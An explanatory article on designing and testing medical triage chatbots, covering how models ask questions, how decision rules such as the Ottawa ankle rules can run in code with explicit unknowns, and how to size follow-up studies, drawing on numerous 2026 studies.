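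A prompt can make a model ask questions before it advises, but the model may still leave out the question that matters. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with vague, misspelled messages and gave them to models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply offered home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. When the models were instructed to start with the few questions most likely to change the urgency, no first reply offered such advice before the patient had answered.

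In one case, a vomiting patient suspects food poisoning but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin dose, which can be fatal. The researchers reran this case with a simulated patient who revealed only what the model asked about. Before the script disclosed the missed insulin anyway, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. Three runs of each prompt are too few to compare them. But a builder can't rely on a general instruction to produce a specific question, and should write down the questions that each complaint requires.

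Models learn more from patients in longer interviews, but later rounds add less. In *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026), 11 models interviewed simulated emergency patients, based on hospital records, for up to ten rounds of question and answer. After two rounds, the models had found 19 to 20% of the facts a patient could report. They had found 53 to 54% after six rounds and 58 to 68% after ten. Even after ten rounds, they had found only 43 to 57% of the facts about medical history and medicines, which scope checks often depend on.

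Larger and more expensive models didn't always find more of the facts. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, found 68.0%, more than GPT-5.6 (66.1%) or Claude Fable 5 (63.9%). Models that mixed specific questions with open ones, such as whether anything else was wrong, tended to find more by the end, though Zhu and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the open questions were the reason.

#### Ignoring the answers

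A model can also collect the right facts and fail to use them. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models transcripts of nurse-patient triage conversations and asked them to rate urgency from 1 to 5 at five points in each. The models' agreement with the correct rating didn't improve reliably as the conversation went on. Deleting the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, changed the results at every later point, but deleting later turns made almost no difference.

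When the researchers asked for red flags from the rest of the conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both identified relevant ones, but the extra evidence didn't improve their urgency levels. In a test on 50 conversations, readers could choose when to commit to an answer, and three clinicians tended to wait longer than the models. The clinicians scored 0.887 to 0.943 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones, while the best model scored 0.295.

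Those 50 conversations were computer-generated, and real ones may differ. But the models did no better with more information in another 50 conversations written by clinicians. Turning on the models' extended reasoning didn't solve the problem. A second model wouldn't be much of a safeguard either, because the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct answer.

A strong reason to pair a model with a decision rule is that the rule gives a finding the same weight whenever it comes up in the conversation. If someone says in the eighth message that the back of the outer malleolus hurts, that answer counts as much as it would have in the first.

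Scoring only the final answer can miss all of these failures. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports that one model, given only the opening information and not allowed to ask for more, chose the correct answer to 58 to 69% of medical questions, compared with 86 to 91% when it had the full case. A model that guesses well can therefore get many answers right even if it is poor at asking for the information it needs.

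### What gets lost between people and models

Real users cause problems that don't arise with transcripts or simulated patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to act out in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to decide what might be wrong and where to seek care, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

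| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People given a model did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care and did worse at naming a condition.

Part of the loss occurred because users didn't tell the model everything it needed to know. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

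At least as much information was lost between the model and the user on the way back. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, but only about half of those mentions appeared in users' final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which about a third were right, and left the user to choose among them, which most people aren't able to do.

Models also gave inconsistent advice. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two people described a sudden, terrible headache in nearly the same words. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

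The participants were acting, and someone with a real headache would know more about it than a participant could learn from a printed scenario, but might be too frightened to explain it well. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the loss on the way back to the user doesn't depend only on medical knowledge, which these models already had. Bean and colleagues also tested simulated users, who did better than the real participants and whose scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. The ELICITED results and the vomiting experiment both relied on simulated patients, so they may overestimate what an assistant would learn from a real person.

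### A procedure for asking

An assistant should first ask about red flags, such as a crooked ankle or a pale foot, in a short, separate message. Anyone who reports one needs urgent care, and the assistant doesn't need to ask any more of the rule's questions.

Next come the scope checks, and then whichever question is most likely to change the advice. A question that can't change it is not worth asking. The structure of the Ottawa rules removes several questions:

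- Where the pain is determines which bones to check.
- Someone who took four steps right after the injury passes the walking item, whatever they can do now. (If they have since lost the ability to walk, they are getting worse and should be seen anyway.)
- One tender point in the right zone is enough for an X-ray, so the assistant can stop there.

So the assistant needs to ask someone to try walking on a painful ankle only if they couldn't walk at first and none of the bones is tender. It makes sense to check the outer malleolus before the other bones, because clinicians in the Bristol study found it tender in 28 of 50 patients. The order affects how long the conversation takes but not the result, as long as the assistant checks every required item before clearing anyone.

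Each question should cover one finding, in words that need no medical knowledge:

| Item in the rules | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Walking, at the time | "Right after it happened, could you take four steps, even with a limp?" |
| Walking, now | "Can you take four steps now, even with a limp? Hopping doesn't count." |
| Outer malleolus | "Find the bony knob on the outside of your ankle. Press on its lowest point, then up the back edge of the bone for 6 cm, a bit more than the short side of a bank card. Does the bone hurt anywhere when you press?" |
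| Base of the fifth metatarsal | "Slide a finger along the outer edge of your foot from the little toe towards the heel. About halfway there is a bump. Does it hurt when you press on it?" |

Nobody has validated these wordings. A builder should watch people try them. Lown and colleagues did this with seven adults and four parent-and-child pairs before their main study, and rewrote unclear instructions as a result. A better test is to have a clinician examine the same ankles afterwards and calculate agreement (kappa) for each item.

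The assistant should then repeat the answers to the person before using them: "You walked to the car after the fall, and pressing on the outer bone doesn't hurt. Is that right?" This catches the model's misunderstandings as well as the person's. In one run by Hua and colleagues, a 60-year-old with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep". The model took "drink" to mean water and approved of small sips. A relative's opinion that it's only a sprain doesn't answer any of the questions, so the assistant should still ask them.

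One open question, such as "Is there anything else that worries you about it?", gives the person a chance to mention symptoms the rule doesn't cover, like a snap at the back of the ankle.

The assistant should stop asking questions when it finds a red flag, when the rule is positive, or when it has every answer needed for a negative result. If the person still can't answer a question after a second, clearer explanation, the assistant should record the finding as unknown and move on. More questions about it are unlikely to help, and the person may give up before getting any advice.

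In the randomised study, much of what the assistant said did not get through to users, so the advice should be a single recommendation with a time and a place, not a list of possible conditions. The assistant can then ask the person to say in their own words what they will do and what would make them seek care sooner. None of these studies tested that step, but it takes only one message, and the answer shows whether the person has understood.

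## Applying the rule in software

Once an assistant has someone's answers, it has to turn them into advice. A builder can divide that work between a language model and ordinary code in three ways:

- The model judges freely. It reads the conversation and decides, from what it learned in training, whether the person with the twisted ankle should go in.
- The model reads the rule and judges. Its prompt contains the Ottawa ankle rules, and it decides what they imply for this person.
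- The model extracts the findings and code applies the rule. The model only records whether, say, the outer malleolus is tender, and a few lines of fixed code work out the result.

Two teams compared these designs in the autumn of 2026, one with telephone triage protocols and the other with rules for pregnant women and newborns. In both, giving the model written rules produced most of the gain. Moving the decision into code changed accuracy much less, but it made mistakes easier to trace and let the builder control what happens when an answer is missing.

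### Running a triage protocol in code

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, describe a system that carries out the Schmitt-Thompson protocols. It starts from the note a nurse writes during a call:

1. The model extracts the caller's age, sex and main reason for calling.
2. A search compares the note with the titles of 314 adult protocols and keeps the 50 closest. The model picks one of them.
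3. The model answers every question in that protocol with true or false.
4. Code goes through the answers from the most urgent level of care downwards. The first "true" sets the level.
5. If that question points to a more suitable protocol, the system switches to it and repeats steps 3 and 4.

The model assesses each part of a question and code combines the results, so the model never chooses the level of care itself. One question, for example, covers whether the caller is vomiting and whether the vomit contains blood, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once.

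The researchers tested the system on 566 short notes, each with a correct level of care, and compared it with three simpler uses of the same model, GPT-5.2.

| What the model worked with | Correct level | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the levels and their definitions | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| The same list and a web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| The chosen protocol, in the prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
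| The protocol's questions, with code setting the level | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Putting the protocol in the prompt raised accuracy by 43 percentage points, and having code set the level raised it by another five. Web search barely helped, so the model needed this particular protocol rather than more medical text.

The unaided model also made the same mistakes repeatedly. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 50 of the notes and scored its answers on five broad levels of urgency. On 12 of those notes, the model was wrong in every run, so asking it several times and taking the majority answer wouldn't have helped.

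#### Why the 95% is optimistic

The protocols' publisher, whose software partner developed the system, wrote the test notes. A language model drafted each note to test one question in one protocol, and nurses then edited and checked it. Each note will therefore usually contain the fact needed to answer its question, so the test measures how faithfully the system follows the protocols more than how well it would triage real callers. The system chose the correct level for 98% of the 50 notes and five expert nurses did so for 94.4%, a difference of only about two notes.

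Accuracy was much lower on vignettes written by other researchers, at 41% on a set of 43 and 58% on a set of 37. In more than half of the errors on the larger set, no question evaluated to true, so the system gave no level. Most errors on the smaller set were wrong levels. Clinical experts thought the vignettes lacked details that the protocols require and that a clarifying question would be needed to assign a level.

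The system can't ask questions, and it counts any finding the note doesn't mention as absent. This may suit a nurse's complete note but not someone's first message about an ankle. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that marks unmentioned findings as unknown and asks about them.

A developer who copies this design also has to decide what to do when no question gets a positive answer, which happened with 9 of the 566 notes. In these protocols, even home care requires a positive answer to one of its own questions, so these callers have no recommendation yet and the software shouldn't default to telling them to stay at home.

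### Rules that clinicians can edit

Noora Health, a non-profit, runs a WhatsApp service in India for families who have left hospital, and its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, software that marks possible emergencies for those nurses but never writes to the families itself.

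A model first translates each message into English. It then picks out any context, such as the stage of pregnancy, and any symptoms from a list of 184, using a vocabulary of 745 phrases that patients use for them. Code then applies rules that Noora's clinicians wrote, initially 231, which form a triage protocol rather than a decision rule. For instance, burning urination during pregnancy counts as an emergency only with a fever, and reduced movement of the baby counts only after the first trimester.

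The team tested four versions on 427 real messages, of which 147 were emergencies. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges from a list of danger signs (the old system) | 83 | 44 |
| Model reads the written rules and judges | 123 | 87 |
| Model extracts symptoms, code applies the rules | 119 | 71 |
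| The same, with context inferred from the message (TRACE) | 119 | 73 |

TRACE caught 81.0% of emergencies, compared with 56.5% for the old system. It caught 36 more emergencies and raised 29 more false alarms. The written rules explain most of the improvement, since the model did about as well when it was given the rules and made the decision itself. The differences between the last three versions could all be due to chance.

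TRACE still missed 28 emergencies, or 19%. That might be tolerable in a system that helps nurses prioritize messages, but not in an assistant that tells people they can stay at home.

Inferring context from the message made no measurable difference. This may be because the service already keeps a profile of each patient, which can include the due date or the baby's age. An assistant without any information about its users might not get the same result.

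#### What the 17.8% measures

Since June 2026, TRACE has triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies. Jagga and colleagues report an over-escalation rate of 17.8%, meaning that nurses marked that share of the flagged messages as false alarms. That is about 5,080 messages, or 3.3% of all those triaged. The 17.8% rate isn't comparable with the over-triage rates for chatbots, which are shares of the people who needed less urgent care.

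The true share of false alarms may be higher. In the test set, where two clinicians labelled every message, 38% of TRACE's flags were false alarms. Nurses work under time pressure and may not correct every flag. Live messages may also be easier to classify, since TRACE flagged 26% of the test messages that weren't emergencies but only 18.7% of all live messages. The team reports no increase in missed emergencies, but that finding depends on nurses noticing and reporting them.

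#### Tracing and fixing mistakes

Because TRACE records each step, the team can see where a mistake arose. One pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, so clinicians needed to widen it. Another woman asked what to do about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model wrongly recorded that she had trouble breathing herself. The rule was fine in her case, but engineers had to correct the extraction.

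Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch without touching the model's prompt. Jagga and colleagues consider it an advantage that adding rules doesn't require rerunning an expensive evaluation. But a new rule can be wrong. One existing rule, which flagged any prolonged bleeding after birth, turned out to be too broad. A builder can save the findings extracted from a test set and rerun only the code after each change. This costs almost nothing because the model doesn't have to process the messages again.

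Code will follow a bad rule every time. As a safeguard, the model could report anything on a fixed list of red flags, at any point in the conversation, and code would then escalate. This would be safer than letting the model overrule the rule. GPT-5.2 over-triaged 44% of the telephone notes when it judged freely, so a model that could raise the urgency without restriction might bring back blanket escalation.

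### Choosing which rule to run

An assistant with several rules also has to pick the right one. In *CDR-Agent*, Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested software that chooses among 15 injury rules. It turns the doctor's note and a description of each rule into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects any rule whose description is unusually similar to the note. GPT-4o extracts the findings from the note, and code runs the rule.

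The software chose the right rule for 98.3% of 400 artificial notes, each of which had only one right answer. It chose exactly the right set of rules for only 51.3% of 144 notes from public collections. Those notes were harder because several rules could apply to the same patient, and more than a third of the notes called for none. GPT-4o did worse when it did the whole job in one step (42.6%), though the two methods scored about the same when partly correct choices received credit.

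*Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that language models also had trouble choosing the right medical calculator. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly in 66% of 100 cases, while two medical trainees averaged 79.5%. Newer models may do better. A builder with only a few rules can avoid the problem by listing which rule to use for each complaint.

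#### Chatbots that follow flowcharts

*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built around 100 yes-or-no flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide published in 2011. The chatbot picked the right chart for a patient's opening message 84.7% of the time. Many mistakes came from messages that fitted more than one chart, such as those mentioning both chest pain and shortness of breath.

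Once it was on a chart, the chatbot handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, meaning that it either moved to the correct next step or stayed on the question to clarify. At that rate, if errors are independent, it has about a 93% chance of getting through an eight-question chart without a mistake. Including the chance of starting on the wrong chart lowers that to about 79%.

Language models wrote all the opening messages and replies, and real people may be harder to understand. The tests also measured only whether the chatbot followed the flowcharts, so they can't show whether the flowcharts give good advice. The chatbot looks up the flowcharts, so clinicians can edit one without retraining a model. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* incorrectly describes the chatbot as "trained on" them.

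When a reply is uncertain, the chatbot stays on the question and tries to confirm the answer. This avoids following the wrong branch, but someone who can't tell whether a bone hurts could be stuck there. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a third path for uncertain answers, which could lead to a different question or to a clinician.

### Extracting findings accurately

However good the code is, it will give the wrong result if the model misreads the findings. Narang, Devisetti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating human–large language model interaction in clinical prediction rule calculation*, had a language model extract findings from emergency physicians' notes for four rules about injured children. On 450 visits that the researchers hadn't used to develop the prompts, they compared the resulting risk categories with a reference standard:

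| Rule | Correct risk category |
|---|---|
| Head injury, younger children (under two) | 91% |
| Head injury, older children | 97% |
| Neck injury | 95% |
| Abdominal injury | 98% |

The model was no worse than expert reviewers, within a margin set in advance, for every rule except the one for the youngest children. It also found 34 mistakes by the reviewers, and the review changed the risk categories of 11 children.

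These results are encouraging for extraction, but doctors wrote the notes after examining the children, and doctors often record what they looked for and didn't find. Someone typing about their own ankle is less likely to list the places that don't hurt, so an assistant will have to deal with many more missing details.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, used a safeguard against invented findings. The model had to copy the exact words that supported each finding, and if those words didn't appear in the note, code changed the finding to unknown. This safeguard wouldn't catch words the model had misunderstood, like those about the unborn baby's lungs, but it takes little effort and gives a reviewer a quote to check.

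### Why unknown must not become absent

Each finding needs three possible values: present, absent and unknown. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) includes a good instruction for the model, which may answer "no" only when the text explicitly says so and must otherwise answer "not documented". A denial about someone else doesn't count, so "no family history" of a problem doesn't show whether the patient has it.

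It is easy to write code that mistakes a missing finding for a negative one. CDR-Agent's program for the NEXUS neck criteria looks up five findings and sets any that are missing to false. If all five are false, it returns "Imaging not necessary". The program would therefore clear a patient whose note was empty. By contrast, MDCalc's *Ottawa Ankle Rule*, an online calculator, displays a prompt to fill in the required fields before it gives a result.

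Xiang and colleagues chose this default to stop the model from guessing values that would lead to needless scans, and they say clinicians could fill in the gaps in practice. On the public notes, their software recommended imaging for 68.3% of the patients who seemed to have been scanned, compared with 93.6% when GPT-4o did everything itself. Xiang and colleagues attribute the lower rate largely to missing information, and the default probably contributed. GPT-4o had inferred from the notes who had been scanned, and many scans find nothing, so the software did not necessarily miss a third of injuries.

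#### Models decide too early

Telling a model to judge whether it knows enough does not reliably work. In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on medical scores with some items missing. They tested a model on a score only if it had first explained that score correctly. The known items were sometimes enough to determine the answer, and when they weren't, the model should have said it could not decide.

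GPT-5.2 recognised only 11% of the unsettled cases with a plain prompt and 57% when told to reason step by step. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 57% to 77% with a prompt that encouraged it to admit uncertainty. But prompts and models that did better on unsettled cases tended to do worse on settled ones, where the models wrongly said they couldn't decide. In 81.6% of the 125 errors examined from step-by-step reasoning, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item and used it to decide.

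Code can do this check exactly by trying every possible value of the unknown findings. If the result never changes, the assistant can stop asking. Otherwise, it asks about a finding that could change the result.

#### What the error costs

Vera Zúñiga tested this method on 1,200 artificial emergency cases and six medical scores, including PERC. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the findings, and a simulated clinician answered questions. In the single-agent comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 read the note, chose the questions and gave the answer with a calculator.

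| How the system handled missing findings | Correct risk category | Questions per case | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about all of them | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Asked only if the answer could change the result | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Let Claude Opus 5.5 decide what to ask | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| Treated them as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |

When missing findings were treated as normal, about one patient in 12 was under-triaged. In a further experiment, this method was right in 96.4% of cases when 10% of the findings were missing, but in only 82.4% when half were. First messages to an assistant are probably closer to the half-missing case.

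The agent did well, so the case for fixed code can't rest on capable models always getting these scores wrong. But when the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or couldn't answer, the agent's accuracy fell to 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for the code that asked only useful questions. The agent also answered before it had enough information in 2.7% of cases, which the code never did.

With this less reliable clinician, treating missing findings as normal gave the highest accuracy, 88.0%, because the other methods sometimes declined to answer, which counted as a mistake, and this one rarely did. A builder who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose a more dangerous system, one that under-triaged 8.4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the code that asked questions.

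### A worked ankle conversation

To run the Ottawa rules, code needs definitions that allow for unknowns:

- If the pain is in the right zone, the rule is positive if bone tenderness or the walking item is present and negative only if all of these findings are absent. Otherwise the result is undetermined.
- The walking item is present if the person failed both times, absent if they managed four steps on either occasion, and otherwise unknown.

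Suppose a 34-year-old woman writes that she rolled her ankle stepping off a kerb two hours ago. The outside is swollen and sore, her husband says it's just a sprain, and she wants to know if she needs an X-ray. The model records the time, the swelling and where it hurts, but not her husband's opinion. Everything else is unknown, including whether she has any red flags, so the assistant asks about those first.

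| Purpose | Finding | What she writes | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag | Crooked ankle or foot | "Puffy but straight" | Absent |
| Red flag | Pale or numb foot, or bone through the skin | "No, none of that" | Absent |
| Other injury | Snap or pop when it happened | "Didn't hear or feel one" | Absent |
| Scope | Under 18, pregnant, drunk, hit her head, another painful injury, or reduced feeling in the legs | "I'm 34, and no to all of those" | Absent |
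| Scope | Swelling that hides the bone | "I can still feel the knob" | Absent |
| Scope | Injury over ten days old, or a return visit for it | "Two hours ago, haven't seen anyone" | Absent |
| Rule | Pain around the malleoli | "All round the outside knob" | Present |
| Rule | Pain in the midfoot | "No, my foot's fine" | Absent |
| Rule | Unable to take four steps right after the injury | "I limped home, and I'm still limping about" | Absent |
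| Rule | Tender outer malleolus | "Sore in front of it, but not when I press the bone" | Absent |
| Rule | Tender inner malleolus | "No" | Absent |

The assistant asks about a snap because the NHS page *Ankle pain* lists a snap, grinding or popping noise as a reason to contact 111. The scope checks add two exclusions from a Scottish NHS guideline on the Ottawa rules, pregnancy and head injury, to the record described earlier.

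She passes every scope check, so the code runs the rules. She has pain in the malleolar zone, but she does not meet the walking criterion and has neither tenderness finding, so the ankle rule is negative. She has no midfoot pain, so the foot rule is also negative and the assistant does not need to explain where the navicular is.

Because patients in the Bristol study missed a quarter of the tender outer malleoli, the advice below is suitable only if the builder has shown that people who get this result from these questions have a fracture risk below the chosen threshold:

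> You're unlikely to have a break that needs a cast, so you don't need an X-ray today. Go to an emergency department straight away if your foot turns pale or numb, or your ankle changes shape. If you can no longer take four steps, have your ankle checked the same day. If the pain or your walking hasn't improved by Tuesday, see a doctor.

Tuesday is five days away in this example, the early end of the range that Stiell's team gives. Notts APC, an NHS prescribing committee in Nottinghamshire, advises patients to seek help sooner, if they haven't started to improve after three to four days. A named day is easier to act on than "in five days", and the software can work it out from the date of the injury.

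#### The same conversation with one unknown

Now suppose everything is the same except her answer about the outer malleolus. She presses where the assistant tells her to and writes, "It hurts, but I can't tell if that's the bone or just the swelling." The assistant explains again, with a picture, but she still isn't sure, so the model records the finding as unknown.

The code tries both possibilities and finds that she needs an X-ray only if the bone is tender. The result is undetermined, and no remaining question can settle it. Software that treated an unknown finding as absent would send her the same reassuring message as before.

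The assistant can instead compare her fracture risk with the threshold. Based on the figures for emergency patients, her risk is roughly 21% if the rule is positive and 1.4% if it is negative. With a threshold of 2%, she should be seen if the chance that the bone is really tender is above about 3%. If only 5% of the assistant's users have a fracture, that chance has to be above about 23%. Clinicians found the outer malleolus tender in more than half of the Bristol patients, so she should be seen in either case.

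She has no red flags and can walk, so she doesn't need an ambulance or a night in an emergency department. The assistant can tell her that it couldn't determine whether the bone is tender, that someone should examine the ankle within the next day, and that she should go to an emergency department immediately if her foot turns pale or numb or the ankle changes shape.

An unknown answer doesn't always affect the result. If pressing on the inner malleolus had clearly hurt, the rule would have been positive regardless of how the outer one felt. If she hadn't known whether she could take four steps now, the walking criterion would still not have been met, because she limped home after the injury.

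The software should record her result as undetermined and note which finding caused this, so the builder can see which questions people have trouble answering.

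## Testing the complete assistant before and after release

The reassuring message for the woman who rolled her ankle on a kerb is suitable only if people who get it have a low enough risk of fracture. The published accuracy of the Ottawa rules can't establish that, because clinicians examined the patients in those studies. When an assistant applies the rules to what people report about their own ankles, the combination is a new test, and the builder has to measure its accuracy separately.

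### Why the published accuracy does not transfer

An assistant can miss a fracture if the person presses in the wrong place, the model records the answer wrongly, or the person misunderstands the advice. Suppose the rule catches 97% of fractures when a clinician applies it, and each of these three errors causes another 3% to be missed. If the errors are independent, the assistant catches 0.97^4, or 88.5%, of fractures and misses 17 of 150 instead of four.

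Errors can also lead to unnecessary escalation, as in Bristol, where patients' self-examinations missed no fractures but didn't rule one out for anyone. Testing each part separately won't show which result to expect. In the randomised study by Bean's team, the models did well when tested alone but poorly when people used them.

People already ask untested general chatbots about their ankles, so holding a rule-based assistant to a stricter standard could leave them with something worse. A 2025 review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, gives this objection some support. Across the studies it covers, average accuracy at choosing a level of care was 47 to 62% for laypeople and 58 to 70% for language models. But it ranged from 26 to 88% for purpose-built symptom apps, so a specialised tool isn't necessarily better.

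The objection is a good reason to judge a new assistant against what people would otherwise use rather than against perfection, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. Most of the chatbots tested so far err by sending too many people in for care, and adding a rule is meant to send fewer. The new assistant could therefore miss cases that the old one didn't, and the builder won't know how many without following people up. The objection is stronger if the existing chatbot already lets many people stay at home, because nobody is counting the cases it misses either.

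### Designing the study

The study should enrol every adult who reports a twisted ankle, when they ask the assistant about it. Recruiting in an emergency department is a sensible first test and is quicker because more of the patients have fractures. But everyone there has already decided to seek care, so the results may not apply to people at home. The count should include people who abandon the conversation, since they leave without advice.

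#### Start with a nurse giving the advice

In the first stage, the assistant can ask its questions and record its advice while a nurse reads the conversation and tells the person what to do. Vaillancourt's team protected patients in a similar way by having paramedics assess necks with a rule but immobilise everyone as usual.

In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper raises a related method, shadow deployment, in which researchers record a system's outputs but keep them out of patients' care, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

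This stage measures how accurate the advice is, but not whether people understand it or act on it.

#### Compare it with the alternatives

If the first stage goes well, the researchers can randomly assign people to the new assistant, to the advice they would usually get, or to a nurse line. They should record the advice people receive and what people then do.

The study doesn't need a separate group for blanket escalation, because once the researchers know who had a fracture, they can work out what would have happened if everyone had sought care in person. This method slightly favors blanket escalation, since some people ignore advice to seek care.

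Leaving out a comparison with blanket escalation can make a result look better than it is. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care for 89% of vignettes. But half of the 50 vignettes described patients who needed immediate emergency care, so a system that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies.

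Comparing the safety of two services also requires enough emergency cases to detect a difference. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the NHS 111 online symptom checker, again using vignettes. The NHS tool classified every non-emergency correctly, while both chatbots over-triaged a kidney infection. Both chatbots caught all five emergencies, while the NHS tool caught four and offered a nurse call for the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. A difference of one case in five is too small to show which service is safer.

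#### Follow up the people told to stay home

The study has to follow up everyone in the same way, just as a study validating a telephone protocol does. Otherwise, it would miss a fracture in someone told to stay at home.

For ankle injuries, researchers could telephone everyone after about six weeks to ask about X-rays, casts and walking, and check medical records where they have permission. Because the radiation dose is tiny, they could also offer an X-ray within a few days to a random sample of the people the assistant told to stay at home. Whoever decides whether a fracture was significant shouldn't know what the assistant advised.

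A study can overlook most of the assistant's misses if the researchers can't reach everyone it advised. Suppose the assistant tells 1,000 people to stay at home and the researchers reach 800 of them, four of whom (0.5%) had a fracture. If 10 of the other 200 (5%) also had one, the true risk is 1.4%. A report should give the number of people the researchers couldn't reach and show how much their outcomes could change the result.

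#### Report the two errors separately

Overall accuracy can hide missed cases when a condition is rare, so the report should give the share of people with the condition who were told to stay at home and the share of people without it who were sent in for care.

It should also break down both shares by language, age and literacy. Someone who struggles to read "press up the back edge of the bone" may give a wrong answer that looks as definite as a right one. According to Innolitics's summary, the tests in the FDA's discussion paper also cover performance across demographic groups, dialects and literacy levels.

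### How many people the study needs

If a study includes 300 people with the condition and the assistant misses none of them, the true miss rate is probably below 1%, by the same calculation as for derivation studies. Most people who ask won't have the condition, so the study needs many more than 300 conversations.

| Share of users with the condition | Conversations to show a miss rate below 3% | Conversations to show a miss rate below 1% |
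|---|---|---|
| 15% | 670 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 15,000 |

All these figures assume that the assistant misses nobody and that follow-up reaches everyone. If the assistant misses one person, a study needs about 470 people with the condition instead of 300 to meet a 1% limit, or roughly 23,700 conversations at 2% prevalence. An assistant with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 people without a miss, so a good assistant can easily fail the smaller study.

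Busy services have enough conversations, since TRACE alone triaged more than 150,000 messages in its first months. Follow-up is the expensive part.

Checking the miss rate in subgroups takes even more people. If 60 of the 300 are over 65 and the assistant misses none of them, the miss rate for older people could still be as high as 5%. If 30 used the assistant in Spanish and it misses none of them, the rate for Spanish speakers could be as high as 9.5%. Most builders won't be able to enrol 300 affected people in every group before release, so they should publish these upper limits and keep collecting data on each group afterwards.

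A 1% miss rate is a suitable target for a condition such as a heart attack, but it is too strict for ankle fractures. The Ottawa rules miss up to about 3% of fractures when clinicians use them, so an assistant applying them would have to do better than the rules to meet it. A better target for ankles is a fracture risk below the decision threshold among people told to stay at home. If 1,000 such people are followed up and eight have a fracture, the risk is 0.8%, with an upper confidence limit of about 1.6%, which is low enough for a 2% threshold.

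Clearing 1,000 people would take about 3,000 conversations if the assistant clears a third of its users, as the rule does when clinicians apply it, and about 6,000 if self-examination halves that share. The researchers also have to report the miss rate, because a low fracture risk among the people cleared may only mean that fractures are rare.

### What a prospective study has shown

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults described their problem to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors used the patient's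 chart to establish the final diagnosis.

AMIE did well at history-taking. For the 98 patients who also kept their appointment, its list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Doctors who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's plans and those of the patients' clinicians about equally safe, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

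The study doesn't show whether AMIE can decide who needs to be seen. Every patient already had an appointment, and clinic staff had ruled out emergencies, so AMIE couldn't wrongly keep anyone at home. The patients never saw its management plans. The study also had no comparison group.

A doctor watched each of the 100 conversations live and could stop it if the patient was at risk. None needed stopping, which is compatible with a true rate of needed stops of up to about 3%. But doctors spoke up in three conversations, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to correct the date of an operation, and once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, which is part of safety-netting. Without a doctor watching, that third patient might have gone home with unclear instructions.

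The patients were also easier to serve than the public. They had to have English as their primary language and use a computer rather than a phone, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, while at least half of the participants were under 50. Of the 114 people who started, 14 didn't finish, five because the system failed. Two others had to stop because their real concern was different from the one on their chart and fell outside the study. An assistant that picks a rule from someone's first message could similarly pick the wrong one if that message doesn't mention their real concern.

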